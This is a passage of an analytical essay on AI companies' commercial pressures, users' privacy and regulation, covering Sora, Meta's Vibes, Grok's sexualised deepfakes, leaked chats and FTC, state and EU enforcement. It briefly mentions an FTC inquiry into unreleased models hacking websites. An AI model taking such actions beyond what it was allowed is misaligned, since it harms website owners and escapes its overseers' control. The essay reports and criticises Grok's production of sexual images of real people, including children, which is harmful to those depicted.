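Even $1 million a day is under 1% of the cash OpenAI expects to burn in 2026. The shortage of chips was probably more pressing than the money, because chips used to make videos weren't available to serve programmers, whose employers pay. By then OpenAI was trying hard to win business customers from Anthropic. The Decoder also cites copyright disputes, the difficulty of moderating video and competition from cheaper Chinese models, but judges that weak demand was probably the deciding factor. Altman had said at launch that OpenAI would discontinue the app if it didn't satisfy users.

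These explanations are compatible. OpenAI had to cut something because computing power was scarce and it wanted more of it for business customers. It cut Sora because interest in the app was falling. If Sora had been growing like ChatGPT, OpenAI would surely have found enough chips to keep it running.

The closure is good evidence of commercial pressure, but it doesn't fit critics' usual expectation that a lab that needs money will build whatever holds people's attention. OpenAI needed money badly, yet it gave up its most TikTok-like product and a Disney investment equal to about 2% of its expected cash burn for the year. Commercial pressure favours products that make money, and a fading video feed made little compared with selling coding tools.

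OpenAI's good intentions for the Sora feed were never seriously tested. The company began showing adverts in ChatGPT six weeks before it announced Sora's closure. If Sora had kept a large audience, managers would soon have had to choose between their promise about viewing time and the chance to show more adverts.

### Vibes and Meta's existing network

Meta launched Vibes in its Meta AI app in September 2025, a few days before Sora. Users could make a video from a description or remix someone else's, then post it to Vibes or share it to Instagram and Facebook. Early reviews were negative. In *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*, the New Statesman's reviewer wondered whether the TikTok model could work when nearly everyone involved was a bot (Dorn, 2025).

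Vibes can be much less popular than Sora needed to be and still benefit Meta. OpenAI had to persuade people to bring their friends to a new app, whereas Meta already has the friends, the advertisers and two very large feeds where a good AI video can find viewers. A video made in Vibes can earn advertising money on Instagram even if nobody opens Vibes. In most countries, Meta can also use people's activity in Vibes to personalise adverts, as it does with their Meta AI chats. Meta could therefore lose money on Vibes indefinitely and still consider it worth having.

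In October 2025 Zuckerberg told investors that people were coming back to Vibes and that its use was growing quickly from week to week. He didn't say how many people used it, and almost any new product grows quickly in its first month. *Meta offers insights on individual platform growth* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the usage notes Meta published with its quarterly results a year later covered only Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Companies tend to publish figures they are proud of, so the omission of Vibes is weak evidence that it has stayed small. Without a count of daily or returning users, outsiders can't tell whether Vibes has succeeded where Sora failed or has only lasted longer because its owner has more money.

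Meta's approach to likeness has also been looser than Sora's. In July 2026 it updated its image generator to let users tag Instagram profiles and remix public posts (Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s new AI option allows remixes of public IG posts*). People who make a recording so that friends can put them in videos know what they are agreeing to, but a holiday photo posted in 2019 was shared only for people to look at, and others in it may not have agreed to anything.

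### Grok's sexualised images

The worst harm so far came from Grok's image tool on the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, anyone on X could type a request under another person's photo, and Grok would publish an altered copy. Users asked it to undress people, some of them children, or put them in sexual positions. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, adds that some images showed children being physically harmed.

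Software for making fake nudes had existed for years, but users had to find it and then find somewhere to post the result. On X, the photo, the tool and the audience were in one place. Grok's reply often appeared below the original photo, where the person in it and their followers would see it. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* similarly says that putting Grok inside X gave its deepfakes a much wider reach.

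The most quoted estimate, from the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, is that Grok posted three million sexualised images in a matter of days (LexisNexis, 2026). The group extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 of the about 4.6 million images Grok had posted. A New York Times review published at the same time found at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women out of 4.4 million. The figures differ partly because the campaign group also counted men and children, and both depend on what counts as sexualised. A picture of a woman in a bikini could count whether Grok had undressed a real person or invented one.

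Vergnolle writes that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The figure is the campaign group's estimate of sexualised images that appeared to show children, so "at least" is too strong, and some of the images may not meet the legal definition of abuse material. About 100 such images in a sample of 20,000 would give a total of 23,000, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. Even the lowest figure means well over a thousand images of children a day, so these corrections don't make the case much less serious.

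xAI's response came in stages. On 9 January X limited Grok's image tools there to paying subscribers, which the British government said merely turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. Less than a week later X announced that it would stop Grok from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Musk also planned to block sexualised images in places where making them was illegal, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Grok Targeted by EU for Possible DSA Transgressions* (2026). That would leave the protection of a person in a photo dependent on the laws where the user happened to be.

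The changes only partly worked. Reuters reported that Grok was still making sexualised images of people even when users said those people didn't consent (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026). In June, WIRED found explicit deepfakes of famous women still on Grok's platform, and xAI removed the ones it had been shown (IBTimes UK, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, 2026).

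Commercial pressure may help explain why the tool was reserved for subscribers, and shocking images do bring people to X. But Musk has argued for years that rival assistants are too restrictive, so Grok might have had weak limits even if xAI had needed no money. OpenAI was under at least as much financial pressure when it launched Sora, and it barred graphic sexual content from the feed. The need for income can make a company careless, but it doesn't force the company to release an image editor without safeguards that its competitors already had.

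### Investigations without a verdict

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. By early December neither had announced a decision on the images.

The UK's Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with each other, so Ofcom could examine how X dealt with the risk of deepfakes spreading. But it decided on 3 February that it couldn't investigate xAI, because the Act restricts its power over images made by standalone chatbots (MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026)). Ofcom's powers over the same picture, made by the same model from the same photo, would therefore depend on whether the user had asked for it on X or in a separate chatbot app.

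According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom staff tested X and Grok with their own accounts over the next two months. They found that some users who hadn't verified their age could see pornography on X, and X then fixed the problem. On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints, and began deciding whether X had broken the law. If it concludes that X did, it must issue a provisional decision and let the company respond before imposing a penalty, so that could still take some time.

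The Commission is using the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission announced that it would examine whether X had done this before deploying Grok's features in the EU. The case looks strong, because a platform that lets anyone edit any photo should have expected people to make sexual deepfakes with it. But according to heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*, the Commission saw no need for immediate measures in January because X had repeatedly tried to fix its filters. Later reports from Reuters and WIRED suggest that the Commission was too confident in those fixes.

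Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs new AI rules or should enforce the ones it has. She argues that if regulators can't act effectively on sexual images of children, they have little hope of dealing with more contested harms. Investigators need time to establish what a company knew, but her criticism is fair, and the people in the pictures have waited almost a year.

### The EU ban on nudification

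After the outcry over Grok, EU lawmakers agreed to ban AI systems that make sexual deepfakes, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. It covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent to that particular use. It also covers child sexual abuse material.

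An app built to undress people in images is plainly illegal under this rule. General assistants are harder to classify and face a separate test, which Jarovsky (2026) quotes in full in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The maker breaks the law if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent them and to correct misuse. An assistant shouldn't become illegal because one user defeats a good filter after hours of effort. Grok would very probably have failed this test at the start of January, when a sentence under a photo was often enough to produce such an image.

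The ban may still not cover much of what happened on X. Many of Grok's pictures put people in bikinis or underwear, and a court might decide that these show neither intimate parts nor explicit activity, even though the women pictured would have been just as humiliated. Those images would then be left to national criminal laws or the Digital Services Act.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For small companies, the lower of the two applies. A nudification site with revenue of €2 million a year could therefore be fined at most €140,000. Its owner might treat that as a business expense unless the authorities also took the site down.

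Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU on the day the ban took effect, according to research for Green members of the European Parliament reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over 6 million of them from the EU. It was too early to judge the ban that day, but the sites had known for months that it was coming. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such tools from spreading. This may be more productive than pursuing each site, because nudification businesses rely on app stores, searches or adverts to reach customers.

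A separate EU rule requires AI companies to put machine-readable marks in the images and video their systems make. It began to apply to new systems in August and to older ones on 2 December. The marks should help platforms label synthetic videos, so fewer people mistake them for real events. They do little to protect someone whose picture has been sexualised using Grok, since viewers may know the image is fake and share it anyway.

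### Chats that became public

Text conversations can embarrass users even without generated images. The Meta AI app, launched in April 2025, included a Discover feed of other people's conversations. Chats were private unless the user pressed a share button and then posted them. By June, reporters were finding posts about medical complaints, legal trouble and affairs from users who seemed not to realise that strangers could read them. Some appeared under real names. Meta then added a clearer warning.

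Everyone whose chats appeared in Meta's feed had technically chosen to share them. But in most apps "share" lets people choose recipients, so those who pressed it may well have expected to send the chat to one friend or save it for themselves. People are also unlikely to publish a question about a rash on purpose. Meta had a commercial reason to make posting easy, because a new feed is empty until people post.

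OpenAI made a similar mistake that summer. ChatGPT users could create a link to a conversation and tick a box to let search engines find it. Thousands of these chats, including some about mental health, appeared in Google's results, and OpenAI removed the option on 31 July 2025. The box came with an explanation, but some users who ticked it evidently did not understand that a stranger might find the chat by searching for a few words from it. That August, shared Grok chats also appeared in search results, in larger numbers, and Grok had no such box for users to tick.

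Users can still share a ChatGPT conversation by link, and anyone with the link can open it. Someone who shares a chat to get advice on a message from their landlord therefore shares the rest of the conversation too. Deleting the link stops new visitors but doesn't remove copies people have already made.

OpenAI added group chats in November 2025, first in four Asia-Pacific markets and then worldwide within days. Up to 20 people could join a conversation with ChatGPT, for example to plan a holiday, and ChatGPT replied when somebody mentioned it or when it judged that an answer would help. At launch it didn't use anyone's personal memory in a group or create new memories from one. This was sensible, because an assistant that remembered one friend's pregnancy might have revealed it by steering the group away from a wine tour.

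Group chats may also bring OpenAI new users, since each invitation introduces the product to somebody's friends. Building a social network this way costs much less than generating video, and it relies on people having something to do together. The remaining privacy risk comes mainly from the participants. Someone who pastes a sister's blood test into the family group shares it with OpenAI and every relative in the chat, and the sister's settings can't prevent that.

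## Promises, competition and law as checks on the labs

In July 2026, OpenAI promised not to train on conversations about linked health records, but it dropped the promise in November. Critics can cite this to support their fourth premise, that promises, competition and law are too weak to stop companies from acting against their users.

A commitment is binding if somebody outside the company can enforce it and the company can't withdraw it alone. By this definition, Anthropic's pledge to carry no adverts isn't binding, because Anthropic left itself free to reconsider. Dropping the pledge would be embarrassing after its Super Bowl campaign, but Anthropic could still choose to do so.

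| Check | Who can enforce it | Speed so far | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public promises | The FTC and state attorneys general, if the company misled people | One year to several | Often little in a first FTC case, potentially billions in state cases |
| OpenAI's 2025 undertakings | State attorneys general | No known test in court | Could include a halted release |
| Competition | Users | Days | Lost income |
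| EU platform law | The European Commission | From 15 weeks to two years | Up to 6% of worldwide revenue |

### When breaking a promise is illegal

A lab writes its own terms of use and privacy notice and normally reserves the right to change them. A promise on a help page is even easier to change, because an employee only has to edit the page. OpenAI's American terms have long required individual arbitration for most disputes, so users covered by them can rarely sue as a group over such changes.

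Federal law sets some limits. A company deceives people, in the legal sense, if it says or omits something in a way likely to mislead reasonable customers about a point that matters to them. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent. A broken promise easily fits this definition, but a changed promise is harder to challenge because a company can usually change its policy if it tells people clearly and applies the new terms only to data it collects afterwards. In its 2024 warning to AI companies, the FTC objected to a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment", as quoted in Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024).

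The closest parallel is the FTC's case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course. Gateway's privacy policy said it wouldn't sell, rent or lend customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In 2003 it began renting the information to marketers, including the age range and sex of customers' children. It then rewrote the policy to allow this without telling existing customers. Under a 2004 settlement, Gateway gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals, which is about what OpenAI expects to take in every four seconds in 2026. Gateway also had to get people's consent before applying such a change to data it already held.

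If OpenAI trained on health conversations from before its November change, the facts would look a lot like Gateway's. Training on only later conversations would be easier to defend.

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can fine one that breaks an earlier order. In 2012 the FTC settled charges that Facebook had shared information users were told they could keep private, and Facebook paid nothing. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion for violating that settlement, about 9% of its revenue the year before. The FTC can also order a company to delete what it built with users' data. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo app, delete face-recognition models developed from users' pictures. Losing a frontier model would hurt a lab far more than most fines, so a regulator might hesitate to demand it.

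FTC warnings are less durable than orders. VentureBeat called the agency's 2024 warning late because Google had already updated its policy in July 2023. Senator Markey (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat, pointed out that the FTC has since deleted warnings that companies could exploit people's attachment to chatbots to sell them things.

State attorneys general are a bigger threat, because many state consumer laws allow penalties for a first violation. Arizona's law allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. The states have also moved fairly quickly. A group of them had subpoenaed OpenAI by mid-June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Impact on Users Facing State AG Scrutiny* (2026), and eight states, including Arizona, sued in October.

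Lawsuits can take years to produce a result. Dozens of states sued Meta over children's safety in October 2023 and settled in August 2026. The settlement cost Meta $18 billion and required stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). That sum is about 9% of Meta's 2025 revenue, but it would be half the revenue OpenAI expects this year. The suits against OpenAI are mainly about safety, so a state would need a different case to challenge how ChatGPT targets adverts or ranks shops.

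### What the companies' structures require

OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Users can't sue to enforce that balance. In Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue. In a listed company, the threshold is $2 million worth of shares if that is less than 2%. OpenAI's planned listing would therefore let many more investors sue, though they may not want what users want.

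A nonprofit still controls the corporation. OpenAI first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but changed the plan after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California (Delaware Department of Justice's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025)). *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from the critics at Not For Private Gain, counts 20 concessions and calls the outcome a substantial improvement, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

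OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) includes these undertakings:

- On safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A committee of the nonprofit can demand safety measures or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- OpenAI will keep taking measures to reduce risks to "teens and others".
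- The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or of the corporation's mission.

This is a binding commitment. OpenAI can't end the agreement without California's consent, and a San Francisco court settles any dispute.

But it doesn't mention advertising, shopping or health features. The committee could probably treat dangerous medical advice, or a model that feeds delusions, as a safety problem. It would have to stretch the meaning of "safety" to cover adverts chosen using people's conversations or a ranking of shops that favours those paying a fee. For features like these, the directors can weigh money much as they would at any other public benefit corporation. The clause on teenagers is also so loose that OpenAI could satisfy it by pointing to ChatGPT for Teens, despite that product's poor test results.

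Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control of OpenAI "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)). The nonprofit's board did try once, in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman, but staff and investors revolted and he was back within five days. That failed attempt supports Weissman's conclusion more strongly than the absence of any attempt would.

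Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the directors. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic was never a charity, so the attorneys general didn't have the same grounds to demand undertakings from it. The trust has no specific power over adverts either, and choosing directors is a slow way to influence them.

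### Leaving for another assistant

Users who can switch assistants can punish a company by leaving, without waiting for a court. ChatGPT has nearly half of the American market, according to the states' lawsuits that Levy describes, so its users have well-established alternatives. How hard it is to leave depends on what information the assistant holds about them.

| What the assistant holds | What moving it involves |
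|---|---|
| A payment card | Entering it again |
| Medical records | Linking the hospital account again, if the new assistant allows it |
| Saved memories | Copying them as text and pasting them into the new assistant |
| Past chats | Downloading a file that the new assistant may not be able to use fully |
| An agent's permissions and routines | Setting them up again |

Moving to another assistant is not very hard. Anthropic has let people paste memories from ChatGPT into Claude since October 2025, and a company trying to win customers has good reason to make that easy. The hardest thing to move is probably a personality the user has grown fond of. Some users missed GPT-4o even when OpenAI replaced it with another of its own models.

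The best evidence that people will leave comes from February 2026, when OpenAI agreed to supply the US military. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app nearly quadrupled in a day, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart. Yet ChatGPT's weekly users grew by about a third between then and December. Some of those who left may have come back, and others may have kept using the website. The protest also came before most people could link medical records or a payment card. The labs don't publish whether people who have linked them leave less often than similar users who haven't, which would be more useful to know.

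When a free user leaves, OpenAI loses about 23 cents a month in advertising income, so it would notice only if very many left or if subscribers left too.

Competition also has mixed effects. It led OpenAI to postpone adverts in December 2025, but two months earlier it had pushed the company towards a friendlier model and a target for daily users. Rivals can win customers by pointing to things people dislike, such as adverts, but many people like flattery, and nobody will leave because of a paid ranking they can't see.

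### American regulators and Congress

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Google's parent, Alphabet, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. It also asked how they make money from engagement and how they use what people say in conversations. But the FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct studies that have no specific law-enforcement purpose. More than a year later, it doesn't appear to have published any findings.

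A newer investigation could lead to a lawsuit. The FTC confirmed it on 30 September 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. The main subject is security incidents, such as unreleased models hacking websites, but the FTC also asked for marketing materials and documents on privacy policies, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). The investigation could therefore also uncover a broken privacy promise.

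Members of Congress have mostly written letters. In January 2026 Markey asked seven companies about adverts in chatbots. He asked OpenAI, among other things, whether a conversation about a personal crisis could influence the adverts someone saw later, even if none appeared during it. In February Warren (2026), a Democratic senator also from Massachusetts, asked Google whether its checkout in Gemini would use people's chats to sell them more expensive products or set personal prices. She also quoted technical documentation that she reads as telling companies to hide from shoppers the option to choose which shop data an agent can see. A senator acting alone can't force a company to answer these questions.

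Representative Seth Magaziner's AI Advertising Disclosure Act would make companies disclose when payment has influenced a chatbot's answer (Office of Rep. Seth Magaziner's *Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose* (2026)). It had reached only a House committee when PolicySoup's *H.R. 10146 (119th) Congressional Activities* recorded its progress. The bill targets paid mentions and paid ranking, which OpenAI says it doesn't sell, though it might have applied to the way Instant Checkout ranked shops. But the experiment with e-book readers suggested that disclosure is a fairly weak remedy.

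Markey has also proposed a stronger rule for minors, which would bar companies from using minors' chats for anything except answering them and keeping the chatbot safe. The FTC, the states and private plaintiffs could all enforce it (Office of Senator Markey).

### ChatGPT under the EU's platform law

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the law it is using to investigate X over Grok's images. OpenAI must assess and reduce ChatGPT's risks, including those to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being, by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

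Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) add in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI will face independent audits, give outside researchers access to data and publish a repository of its adverts. The repository must show who paid for each advert and the main criteria for targeting it. Anyone should then be able to check whether a shop targeted conversations about back pain.

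It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the Act covers. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, but many conversations don't involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Stan (2026) explains in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the platform label would have brought protection from liability. But the Act's bans on targeting adverts with sensitive data, such as health data, and on profiling minors for adverts apply to platforms, so they don't seem to cover ChatGPT. European data protection law still limits both practices.

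The Commission can act quickly. In April 2024 it opened a case over a TikTok app that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and, 15 weeks after the case opened, made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. X fought its case, and the Commission took two years to fine it €120 million, partly over its advert repository. OpenAI's maximum fine would be about $2.1 billion, which is 6% of the revenue it expects in 2026.

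A second EU law, the Digital Markets Act, could make it easier to switch assistants. It requires the largest "gatekeeper" companies to let users move their data elsewhere for free. Vermeulen and Lemoine say it no longer looks far-fetched that the Commission will apply the act to ChatGPT.

### The case against early rules

New rules meant to restrain large AI companies could protect them from smaller rivals. State legislators introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbots in 2026, and Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) describes the resulting requirements as increasingly fragmented. OpenAI can afford lawyers in every state, while a start-up with ten employees may have to stay out of some states. Large companies also tend to want their competitors to bear the same burdens. After its settlement, Meta urged competitors to adopt similar safety measures, and OpenAI answered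 the states' lawsuits by calling for policies that cover "the entire AI industry". Both requests are reasonable for children's safety, but they would also raise costs for smaller rivals.

Legislators can avoid much of this by exempting small companies. The EU's extra duties, for example, apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users.

The objection that rules could cut free access depends more on which rule is proposed. Labelling paid answers costs almost nothing. A ban on choosing adverts from people's conversations would cost more. If it reversed a gain as large as the 60% in the invented mattress auction, ChatGPT's advertising income would fall from $3 billion a year to about $1.9 billion, a loss of about 9 cents per free user per month. OpenAI might respond with tighter limits on free accounts, but a loss of that size would hardly justify ending free access altogether.
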